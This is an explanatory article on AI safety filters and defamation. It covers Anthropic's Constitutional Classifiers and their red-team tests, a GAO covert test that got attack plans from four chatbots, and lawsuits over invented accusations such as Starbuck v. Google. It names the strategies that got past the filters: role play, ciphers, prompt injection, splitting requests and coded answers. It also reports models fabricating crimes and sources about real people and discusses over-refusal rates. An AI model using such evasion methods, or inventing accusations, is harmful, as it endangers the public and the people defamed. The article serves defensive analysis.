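Most pictures are easier to check than most text. Nudity and wounds are visible, whereas judging a chemical recipe requires knowing whether it would work. The human raters in the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues agreed closely about sexual content and violence, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.85, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was lower for hate speech (0.61) and stereotypes (0.62), which depend more on culture and context. A product can also hold a picture back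 until it has been checked, whereas text often appears on the screen as the model writes it.

A check for nudity can't determine whether the person shown is real or agreed to the picture. Garraghan told Axios that Mindgard's technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of a particular person, and a lawsuit already accuses Grok of producing sexual deepfakes. Products can refuse to depict people they recognize. *PC²* (2026), a study of politically controversial pictures, found that Midjourney and Google's Nano Banana would not depict many political figures, while the GPT-based products depicted more of them and relied on checking the prompt. Refusing well-known faces doesn't protect a private person whose photo a classmate or former partner uploads. The system then has to judge from the photo and the requested change, usually with no way to ask the person shown.

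## Filters around the model: Constitutional Classifiers and a US government test

Like image products, text products can check both the request and the result. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations with Claude for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside testers have spent thousands of hours looking for serious gaps in these filters and found few. In spring 2026, however, US government investigators got plans for other kinds of attack from four leading chatbots, including Claude, in less than 12 hours each.

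### Training a filter from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow. For chemical weapons, the content to block includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, and the content to allow includes common medicines and school chemistry. Listing what to allow helps keep the filter from flagging every mention of a chemical.

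A language model with no safety training then writes requests that cover the constitution, with harmful and harmless answers to each. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, change the system prompts around them and rewrite them as known types of jailbreak, often combining several changes. A model also generates new attacks, some spread over several turns. Contractors supply ordinary harmless material.

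Training therefore exposes the filter to the same forbidden request in many languages, styles and pretexts. This should help with mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues' term for cases where safety training has covered too few forms of a request. In Anthropic's tests, filters trained on more kinds of variation generally caught more attacks.

The examples train two classifiers, both of which are language models themselves. The input classifier reads the request. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model, which could hide the answer from the second check. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If pₜ is the estimate after token t, the score at that point is the highest estimate so far:

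sₜ = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ).

The system stops the answer once the classifier's estimate passes a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and the estimates for the first four tokens would be 0.01, 0.08, 0.62 and 0.20. The answer stops at the third token, even though the estimate would have dropped below the cutoff at the fourth. Because one mistaken peak can end a harmless answer, training penalises the classifier for raising its estimate too readily.

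As with pictures, a pretext should work less well against the output check than against the input check, because instructions for making a weapon look much the same whoever asked for them.

### What outside testers achieved

Anthropic first gave a prototype to outside testers. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and 183 actively took part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten questions on a list about these weapons. They could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if a judge model rated it at least half as detailed as an answer from a model without safeguards.

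The testers spent more than 3,000 hours on this, by Sharma and colleagues' estimate, and sent in 113 reports. None covered all ten questions, though nine covered more than six. When an answer had to be as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report covered more than five, though the best tester managed six by combining several reports.

In many of the most successful reports, testers exploited the scoring more than any weakness in the filters. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers that earned points because they were so long. The half-detail results may therefore overstate what the testers extracted.

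The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. For everyday use, Anthropic trained a smaller version that covered only chemical weapons and used a longer list of harmless content. It tested this version with 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training examples. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the filters. The 86% isn't typical of jailbreaks, because the researchers had first removed attempts that failed on a model with no safety training.

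The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, notes that this rise was not statistically significant. But the effect was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, and a similar version covering all four types of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic. Broader filters thus seem to refuse more harmless requests.

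In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of the classifiers designed to block chemical weapons content online for a week and invited the public to break it. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions, and they spent about 3,700 hours trying, over about 300,000 chats. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

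The most successful strategies included role play, ciphers, prompt injection, and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones. Training the filters on many pretexts had therefore not made them immune to framing, though Anthropic doesn't say how often role play worked without the other methods.

The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas on its real service it could update them and investigate users who kept setting them off.

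### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that could still get past the separate checks. One breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces that the model puts back together. The other gets the model to disguise its answer so that it makes sense only to someone who has seen the question.

Such attacks also tend to make the model worse at its task. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. An attacker may therefore get past the filters but receive a poor answer. However, the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

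Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the request that led to it. An answer that uses food as code for chemistry is easier to recognise when the classifier can also see the request that set up the code. Running this larger classifier on every answer took 50% more computation than the old pair, so Anthropic added a small classifier that checked every exchange first and sent about 10% of them to the larger one. The small classifier could be oversensitive because a false alarm only led to a second check.

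The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's own hidden states. In the role-play study by Chowdhury and colleagues, these states still separated harmful from harmless requests even when the model went on to answer, which is the kind of signal a probe can use. At each token, the probe multiplies the numbers in the hidden states by learnt weights and adds them up:

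zₜ = w · hₜ + b.

Here hₜ stands for the hidden states from all the model's layers at token t, w for the weights and b for a constant. A high z suggests harm. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns z into a probability.

A single odd token could set off such a probe, so training uses the average of z over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.375, which gives a probability of about 20%. The high-scoring token alone would give more than 99.9%.

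Each training exchange is also labelled only as a whole. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to raise its estimate during those openings too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position in proportion to e raised to its averaged score. If two positions score −2 and 3, the second gets 99.3% of the weight, so the probe learns mostly from the passages that look most harmful. The same weighting heavily penalizes confident false alarms.

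The probe costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute its hidden states anyway. For one open model, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. It also tends to make different mistakes from the separate classifier, so the final decision on a suspicious exchange combines their scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

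If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the total is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8, and with a cutoff of zero the exchange would go through.

The table compares the four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that, on more than five of eight test questions, gets answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Computing use is shown relative to that of the separate input and output classifiers.

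| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic says this version adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

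The final version certainly uses less compute, but the tests don't establish that it is more secure than the other exchange designs. If it had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the plain exchange classifier, testers would still find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. Even at the old design's rate, they would do so about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, and the testers' questions and rewards also changed between designs.

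Results for the two-stage version without the probe depended heavily on who tested it. Testers in the rewards programme found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

Anthropic also describes the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 2025 rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the separate classifiers in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The two middle designs refused slightly less than the final version.

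These filters cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they do not protect against defamation or disinformation. Anthropic describes the technique as adaptable to any topic. But while a filter can identify instructions for purifying a restricted chemical from the text of the conversation alone, detecting defamation would also require establishing whether a damaging statement about a real person is false.

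### Filters that read only the request

Many operators use ready-made filters instead of training their own. The setup that needs the least computation checks the request before the main model runs, so a blocked request never generates an answer. But a framed request may look harmless until the model answers it. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, tested Meta's filter Llama Guard 2 on prompts from AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method. Shown only the request, the filter caught 71.6% of the prompts that AutoDAN had written for a large Llama 3 model.

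In one of their examples, a user asked for a fake news story that would cause panic, and the filter passed the request as safe. The filter can catch such a request when it also sees the model's answer, but by then the operator has paid to generate the answer and the user has waited for it.

Cai and colleagues propose a compromise that relies on the fact that jailbreaks often work on more than one model. Very small models write several draft answers to the request, and the filter checks the request together with the drafts. If the drafts are harmful, the filter blocks the request before it reaches the large model. This reduced missed attacks by 32.4% on average compared with a filter that checked only the request. It also did 17.4% better on average than waiting for the real answer, and cut the delay by 97% on the large Llama model. The results varied so much between attacks and models that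 these averages are a poor guide to any particular case.

Cunningham and colleagues report that OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. The first filter only decides whether a conversation is about biology, and a second, which takes more compute, then checks for dangerous content. A pretext does little to hide the topic, so a first stage of this kind could be hard to get past. But it also sends every question a student asks about biology to the second stage.

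### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter will mostly flag harmless conversations if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It catches 95 harmful conversations and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

In general, if π is the share of conversations that are harmful, t the share of these that the filter catches and f the share of harmless ones it flags, the share of flags that are real is

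πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

When harmful conversations are this rare, lowering f improves this figure far more than raising t does. Raising t from 95% to 100% would add only five real detections. In the table, t stays at 95% and f varies.

| Harmless conversations flagged | False alarms | Harmful conversations caught | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,998 | 95 | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
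| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 16.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 48.7% |

The filters that Cai and colleagues tested judged 98% of harmless prompts correctly, which would still put them in the first row. Anthropic's latest version would be close to the third row or slightly better, because its 0.05% refusal rate on real traffic includes deserved refusals. The true share of harmful conversations is unknown. If it were ten times higher than assumed here, about two thirds of the flags in the third row would be correct.

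The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does with a flag. If the system refuses, an honest user loses one answer, and Anthropic evidently accepts that to guard against weapons that could kill thousands. The user loses nothing when an exchange is sent to a second classifier, so the probe can flag about 5.5% of traffic. Suspending an account is a much heavier penalty, and a company that suspended users after one flag would mostly punish innocent people.

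Counting repeated flags works better. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 people with 20 each, and all 100 harmful ones come from five attackers. If the company investigates anyone with three or more flags, an honest user has about a 0.013% chance of being investigated when f is 0.5%. The company would investigate about seven honest users and all five attackers. More than 40% of the people investigated would be attackers, although fewer than 2% of individual flags were correct.

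This calculation assumes that false alarms are spread randomly across users. In practice, chemists, nurses and thriller writers will trigger them repeatedly because their ordinary questions resemble the forbidden ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Many flags are therefore a good reason to have a person review an account, but not to close it automatically.

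### The US government's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for the US Congress, tested whole products as an ordinary customer would encounter them. It published the results on 18 November 2026 in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked for the study.

Investigators chose the four most-used platforms as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to the task of helping plan a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two to the task of helping plan an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO's results identify the platforms only by letter, so outsiders can't tell which company's product gave which responses.

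All four produced information that someone could use to carry out an attack. The prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, and the reactions included refusals, the removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators got around the safeguards each time with "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". GAO doesn't describe these further, so they may or may not have included framing. Each platform took less than 12 hours to generate its plan, though GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

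GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). This is stronger evidence of danger than most jailbreak studies offer, since they usually rely on a judge model to assess the outputs. It still can't show that anyone could have carried out a plan, which would also take materials, skill and luck.

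The test also can't provide an attack success rate, because the investigators ran it only once on each platform and could adapt to the platform's responses during each long run. All four runs succeeded, which shows that a determined person could get through in spring 2026, but not how many single prompts would fail before one worked. The results wouldn't support a ranking of the companies either, even if we knew which company each letter stood for, because the tasks differed.

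GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but the platforms combined it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That speed helps attackers who would otherwise have spent weeks on research, as well as those who would have given up along the way. Measuring how much the platforms helped would require a second team to attempt the same tasks with only a search engine.

The four companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, have several layers of protection, and had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. The results therefore describe earlier versions of the products, and nobody has published a repeat of the test to show whether the changes were enough. ABC News reported that Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous and that its misuse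 is a growing risk.

### Why the two results differ

Anthropic's testers spent 1,736 hours on its latest filters and found one serious gap, while GAO needed less than half a day per platform to get past the safeguards. The difference is probably mainly due to the subjects tested. Anthropic's published filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and GAO asked about ordinary explosives and the electricity grid. If the companies had no equally strict filter for those subjects, GAO mainly had to overcome the models' own safety training and more general checks.

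Anthropic has reasons to put its strictest filter on questions about chemical and biological weapons. Such a weapon could kill far more people than a home-made bomb, and few honest users need to know how to produce one. Questions about explosives and power stations are much more varied and come from miners, engineers, journalists and worried residents, so an equally strict filter could raise many more false alarms there.

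The definition of success also differed. Anthropic's testers had to find one strategy that worked on a whole list of questions, while GAO could use any mixture of methods to get one plan. The programmer Simon Willison criticised Anthropic's goal when it was announced, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. Anthropic's results give his objection some support. In the first programme, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, and in the public test 339 people got past the first question. But that question asked about safety precautions, so passing it is weak evidence of danger.

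Sharma and colleagues defend their goal with a simple probability model. An amateur making such a weapon needs correct help at many steps and can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. If the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate their best tester achieved, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the attacker gets one chance at each.

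The same model may explain why GAO's task was easier. If a plan needs only two pieces of information that the attacker doesn't already have, the chance of getting both is 0.6², or 36%, and a second attempt raises it. A filter that lets through part of what someone asks for can therefore be poor protection against a short project even if it works well against a long and difficult one.

One might have expected account suspension to make GAO's work harder than that of Anthropic's testers. In Anthropic's first programme, testers could continue after the filters blocked them, and the researchers counted them as active only if they had been blocked at least three times. On a real service, limiting attempts can be a strong defence. If it takes 198,000 attempts to find one serious gap, and a company closes each account after 20 attempts, an attacker needs about 9,900 accounts.

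That defence is much weaker if the attack takes few attempts, as GAO's results suggest it can, or if the attacker opens another account. An attacker can also practise on an open model, where nobody can suspend them, and then try only the most promising prompts on the commercial product. Cai and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks developed on open models succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. Such practice is less useful against a company's private filters, because the attacker has no copy of them to practise on.

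The two results are compatible. A company can make one narrow class of answers very hard to get if it writes precise rules, trains a filter on requests disguised in many ways and pays for months of testing. GAO's test suggests that the protection available in spring 2026 was much weaker outside such areas.

On 30 November 2026, twelve days after GAO published its findings, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause doesn't affect models already available. It makes sense even if the filters are no worse than before, because a filter that misses the same share of harmful requests allows more damage when the model behind it can give better answers.

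## Defamation: what models will write about real people, and Starbuck v. Google

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages an identifiable person's reputation and reaches at least one other person. A sentence accusing a shopkeeper of fraud is therefore defamatory only if the accusation is false, which a filter can't detect from the wording alone.

A chat model can produce a defamatory sentence about a real person in three ways. It can invent the accusation, as when someone asks who a local councillor is and the answer includes a conviction that never happened. A user can induce it with a leading prompt, such as a request for details of a conviction that the user made up. Or a user can tell the model what to allege and then publish the result. Framing attacks mostly serve this last purpose. The user says that the text is satire or part of a novel, then posts it without that label.

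An AI company can answer a defamation claim by arguing that the prompt caused the false statement. Google, for example, has argued that Robby Starbuck, an American activist who is suing it, misused developer tools to induce false statements about himself.

### What models will write

Few studies measure defamation separately from other abuse. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) collects more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models and sorts them into 15 categories. One category, with 3,994 outputs, combines harassment, defamation and impersonation. The paper defines defamation as content that invents or amplifies verifiably false claims that could damage the reputation of a person or organisation.

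Every model produced harmful content in every category. But the main comparison used harassment tasks to represent the combined category, so its results can't rank models by how readily they defame people. Only nine of the 23 models also received defamation tasks. The researchers set out to collect harmful outputs, so the 3,994 they collected don't give an attack success rate.

The outputs differed in kind as well as severity. In the harassment examples Ma and colleagues describe, Grok wrote explicit abuse, DeepSeek gave step-by-step instructions, and Kimi made up realistic personal details to build a coercive story. Kimi's invented details come closest to defamation, because courts usually treat mere insults as opinion. The team also grouped 1,792 harassment outputs by theme, and 227 (12.7%) were about pressure through a person's reputation, neighbours, business or legal affairs.

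The scoring is poorly suited to defamation. Half of a model's harmfulness score came from an automated scorer, and the other half from a judge model that compared pairs of answers and chose the one with more "actionable dangerous information". By the judge's standard, a detailed guide to harassing someone is worse than a sentence falsely calling a teacher a child abuser, which could end the teacher's career but contains no instructions.

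A smaller test comes closer to the legal problem. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre develop Apertus, a family of open models. Before releasing version 1.5 in October 2026, the developers tested by hand whether it would defame private people. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of test. One looked for something like invention, checking whether the model would mix correct details that identify a real person with false ones about their life. The other looked for something like inducement, using a two-stage prompt to see whether the model would go along with a lawsuit that didn't exist.

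In the biography test, the model refused the vast majority of requests. When it answered, it added a disclaimer or wrote something that readers couldn't reasonably connect with a real person. It rejected the imaginary lawsuit almost every time in English, German, French and Italian, but not in Serbian, which the team included because it has relatively little training data. This may be another case of mismatched generalisation, if the model had little safety training in Serbian.

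Xu, Turki and colleagues give no rates for these tests, but report that the results varied widely between languages and names. General caution may also explain some of the refusals. On a difficult set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% after its first round of fine-tuning and 81.5% in its final version. The larger model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of those prompts should be refused, so only the rise is informative, but a model this cautious may refuse to discuss a private person for reasons unrelated to defamation.

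Neither study tested many pretexts for requesting defamatory text. In the poetry study by Bisconti and colleagues, such requests worked much better in verse than in prose, but the researchers did not check whether anyone would have believed the answers.

### Why the text can't settle the question

Many people have good reasons to write damaging things about others. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in June, includes 30 scenarios about defamation, most of them borderline. This table describes five of the scenarios and lists facts that could decide whether the text is defamatory.

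| What the user wants | What the text doesn't show |
|---|---|
| A harsh restaurant review based on real experiences | Whether the reviewer ate there and the events happened |
| A comic press release about a politician's scandal | Whether readers will see it somewhere that makes the joke clear |
| An exposé of a business owner based on anonymous tips | Whether the tips are true and how carefully the writer checked them |
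| A job reference saying that a manager was fired for theft | Whether the manager was, and who will read the reference |
| A press summary of a lawsuit that nobody has filed yet | Whether the claims are true, and whether the summary will appear before the filing |

American law usually protects fair reports of official proceedings, so in the last scenario the same summary can be riskier the day before the filing than the day after.

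As with ambiguous requests for dangerous information, identical texts can come from honest and dishonest users. But even an honest user can defame someone by mistake, so the filter would need information about both the user's intentions and what the person in the text did.

A system with a search engine can check some of this. For example, it can look for the court case behind an alleged conviction and leave the claim out if it finds none. This should work well against invented statements, as long as the system opens its sources, because a model can invent those too. It works much less well for an exposé, which reports something that isn't yet on record. A filter that blocked every accusation it couldn't confirm would also block original reporting.

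Zhang and colleagues tested something narrower, which was whether a filter can apply an organisation's written rules to a conversation. They built 1,000 conversations on ten subjects, one of them defamation, and wrote three sets of rules for each. The simplest set averaged 16 independent rules. The next averaged 29 and added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest averaged 33 and expressed them in an invented legal framework. The filter had to name exactly the rules that the chatbot had broken, usually five to seven of them. These are the shares of cases, across all ten subjects, in which three systems got the whole list right:

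| System | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

This test is hard because a mistake on any rule makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, a system that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time would get all 16 right in about 52% of cases (0.96¹⁶), close to GPT-5.5's result. A company that only wants to know whether to block an answer may not need every rule judged correctly.

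The results on rules with exceptions are the most relevant to defamation, because defamation law is largely a general rule with exceptions for opinion, satire, fair reports and so on. On these rules, the score of GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a model OpenAI built to apply written policies, rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already arranged. Much of its difficulty therefore came from handling a whole policy at once.

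GPT-5.5's most common mistake with the basic rules was matching words in the conversation to words in the rule without checking who was making the claim, or whether the speaker was affirming or denying it. This accounted for 54% of the failures that the team sampled for these rules. The mistake is serious for defamation, because a filter that makes it might treat "she denies stealing the money" as an accusation of theft. However, attributing a claim to someone else doesn't always make it safe, because a person who repeats a defamatory claim can also be liable for it.

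All the people and organisations in the conversations are fictional, so no accusation in them is true or false of a real person. The benchmark can show whether a filter follows rules about warnings, attribution and refusals, but not whether it can tell a true exposé from a false one.

### Publication, fault and actual malice

A court can demand documents and question witnesses, so it can establish facts that a filter can't. It also considers more than whether a damaging statement was false.

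One requirement of defamation is publication, which means only that the statement reached someone other than the person it describes. A chatbot's answer seen by a single user counts, unless that user is the person it describes.

The other main requirement is fault. In the United States, a private person usually has to show at least that the publisher was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Despite the name, actual malice doesn't require ill will. The plaintiff must prove it at trial by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

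When the publisher is an organisation, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. This is hard to apply to a chatbot because no employee writes or reads an answer before the user gets it. The plaintiff has to show knowledge in some other way, such as through earlier complaints about the same false claim or the way the company designed the system.

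### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck first complained in December 2023, when he found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she told him she had been unable to help and had resigned. Bard became part of Gemini that month. By his account the false statements continued, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

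Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements, dated from 14 August to 17 October, that accused him of sexual offences and other crimes. He says Google's AI made them up, along with sources to support them. Google doesn't contend that they are true.

In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused Google's request to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. At this stage, Delaware courts accept the plaintiff's factual claims and ask only whether he could possibly win, so the ruling doesn't establish that any of those claims are true. Google had assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. The judge accepted that assumption without deciding the point and referred to the "murky waters" of defamation law in this area.

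To show publication to third parties, Starbuck said that the statements had reached his children and colleagues, and that two people had approached him in 2025 about things Google's AI had told them. He also cited an answer in which the AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant falsehoods. Adams replied that it was at least possible that the system tracked its users, had counted correctly and had answered without Starbuck improperly manipulating it.

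That is a very low bar, because a language model normally has no data on how many people have received a particular answer unless the company has connected it to its usage records, and it can easily produce a made-up exact number. If this number turns out to be made up, Starbuck will need to show that real people received the statements. His lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that identifying the two people who approached him may be difficult.

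To argue actual malice, Starbuck relied partly on another answer, in which the AI generated a claim that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics the company's executives disliked. Google asked the judge to infer that "manipulative inputs" had produced the answer. The judge declined, because a court must draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour at this stage. Yet a model has no reliable information about its makers' motives, and its answer may just reflect suspicion in the user's question.

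The ruling on manipulation concerns only two statements that the AI allegedly made about itself, which Starbuck uses as evidence. Adams didn't discuss developer tools or decide whether a company is responsible for a defamatory statement that a user induced. Google can raise the issue again once the court has the prompts.

The letters to the legal department are probably Starbuck's better evidence, because they came before all 22 statements. Neither side gave the court copies, but the judge reasoned that the letters might have identified the same false claims and reached people who could have corrected them and did nothing. If the evidence shows this, Google would have known about the falsehoods before it repeated them. Letters that complained only in general terms would prove much less. Starbuck will also have to show who at Google was responsible, and the judge noted that few earlier cases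 explain how to apply this requirement to AI.

Google also argued that its warnings about mistakes should defeat the claim, since no reasonable reader would rely on the answers and a company that warns of errors isn't acting with malice. The judge left this for later because the court had no evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them.

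Finally, Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Starbuck hadn't described the damage it requires. The judge found his account of emotional distress sufficient under Tennessee law. Starbuck had said that he feared an attack on his family and that the FBI was investigating threats against him. The case can now move to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's records.

### Walters v. OpenAI

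Google relied heavily on a case that Mark Walters, an American radio host, brought against OpenAI. He sued after ChatGPT generated a false claim for a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, but only after discovery.

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Starbuck v. Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Decision after both sides could present evidence | Decision before any evidence |
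| Who received the statement | One journalist, who didn't believe it | Allegedly family, colleagues, two strangers and up to 2.8 million users |
| Warnings about errors | Evidence showed that the journalist had seen them | The court doesn't yet know what users saw |
| Earlier complaints | No evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer was probably false | Posts in 2023 and 2024, and two letters in 2025 |
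| Result | OpenAI won | The case continues |

According to Google, the Georgia court asked whether a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact, and whether the journalist did. Adams found the comparison unhelpful because Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement, and what a reasonable reader would have thought depends on evidence the court doesn't have yet.

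Walters also argued that OpenAI showed malice by marketing ChatGPT as a research tool when it knew that the model made things up. That argument was too general, because knowing that a product sometimes makes mistakes isn't the same as knowing that a particular statement is false. Starbuck's letters could establish that more specific knowledge. *Walters* shows that a claim is weak when the only reader was sceptical and nobody had told the company about the error, so it doesn't protect a company in every case where it has displayed a warning.

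### When the prompt is a good defence

A company sued for defamation over a model's answer can blame the prompt by arguing that the user supplied the accusation, that the person who received the answer knew not to believe it, or that the company had no reason to expect the falsehood. The strength of these arguments should depend on how the model came to produce the statement.

| How the statement arose | Who supplied the accusation | Would the user take it as fact? | Strength of the defence |
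|---|---|---|---|
| The model invented it | The model | Often | Weak |
| A leading prompt induced it | The user in part | Depends on what the user already knew | Varies |
| The user ordered it | The user | Usually not, if the user made it up | Strong, at least until the user publishes it |

When someone asks a neutral question, the company can't blame the answer on manipulation. It can still argue that it wasn't at fault, which may succeed the first time a model invents something about a public figure. That argument gets weaker once the company has received a specific complaint and had a reasonable chance to act.

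Experts could measure how far the user's prompts induced an accusation by taking them from the company's records, removing the leading parts and running both versions many times on the same model. Suppose the accusation appears in 2% of answers to the neutral version and 40% of answers to the leading one. The leading wording then accounts for 38 of the 40 percentage points, and the company has a good argument that the prompt produced the accusation. If the neutral version produces it 30% of the time, the leading wording accounts for only a quarter of the 40% rate.

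A plaintiff can also get a false statement by asking neutral questions many times. If a model makes a false accusation once in 1,000 answers, someone who asks 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of seeing it. The 22 statements in Starbuck's complaint don't show how many attempts produced them. But if a million other people each ask the question once, about 1,000 of them will also receive a false answer. A defendant can therefore cite the plaintiff's persistence to discount the examples he collected himself, but not the false answers given to people who asked innocently.

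If only Starbuck saw an answer, it was not published, however he obtained it. American courts also often reject claims over statements that the plaintiff deliberately invited. So the two people who approached him may matter more than most of his own 22 examples, if he can find those people and show what they read and when.

It also matters which tool produced a statement. Ordinary users of a consumer chatbot see whatever warnings the company displays and usually can't change the system prompt. A developer tool may let users write the system prompt or change how random the output is, which makes it easier to induce an accusation. Google's argument about developer tools would therefore be stronger if those tools produced most of the statements, but it would help little with anything ordinary users saw in Gemini.

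The Apertus tests suggest that a public research project can train its models to reject an imaginary lawsuit almost every time in four languages. A large company will therefore find it harder to argue that its model cannot avoid accepting a false premise in a leading prompt. That would help a private person who has to prove negligence. It would help a public figure much less, because a company can fail to take an available precaution without knowing or suspecting that a particular statement is false.

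In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), an influential case for liability, the American law professor Eugene Volokh argues that a general warning about errors shouldn't protect a company, just as a newspaper can't escape liability by saying that a damaging rumour may be untrue. He also argues that a company can have the knowledge that actual malice requires if it learns its model is making a specific false claim about someone and does nothing to block it. Starbuck's argument about his letters follows the same logic.

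This approach gives companies a chance to correct mistakes before they become liable, but it also gives them a reason to accept every complaint. A politician who really was convicted of a crime could write to deny it. Checking takes time, and the company risks little by blocking all discussion of the person. Users would then lose accurate information about the people most eager to hide it. Blocking only the disputed claim would do less damage, but it is difficult because a model can word the same claim in many ways.

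### Section 230

Section 230, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's defamatory post. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped create or develop.

Volokh argues that Section 230 doesn't cover AI output, because the program composes the words. Jess Miers, an American lawyer, argued the opposite in a 2023 Techdirt article, on the grounds that a chatbot produces nothing until a user prompts it and depends on text that other people wrote. Google didn't rely on Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, so the Delaware ruling doesn't settle the disagreement.

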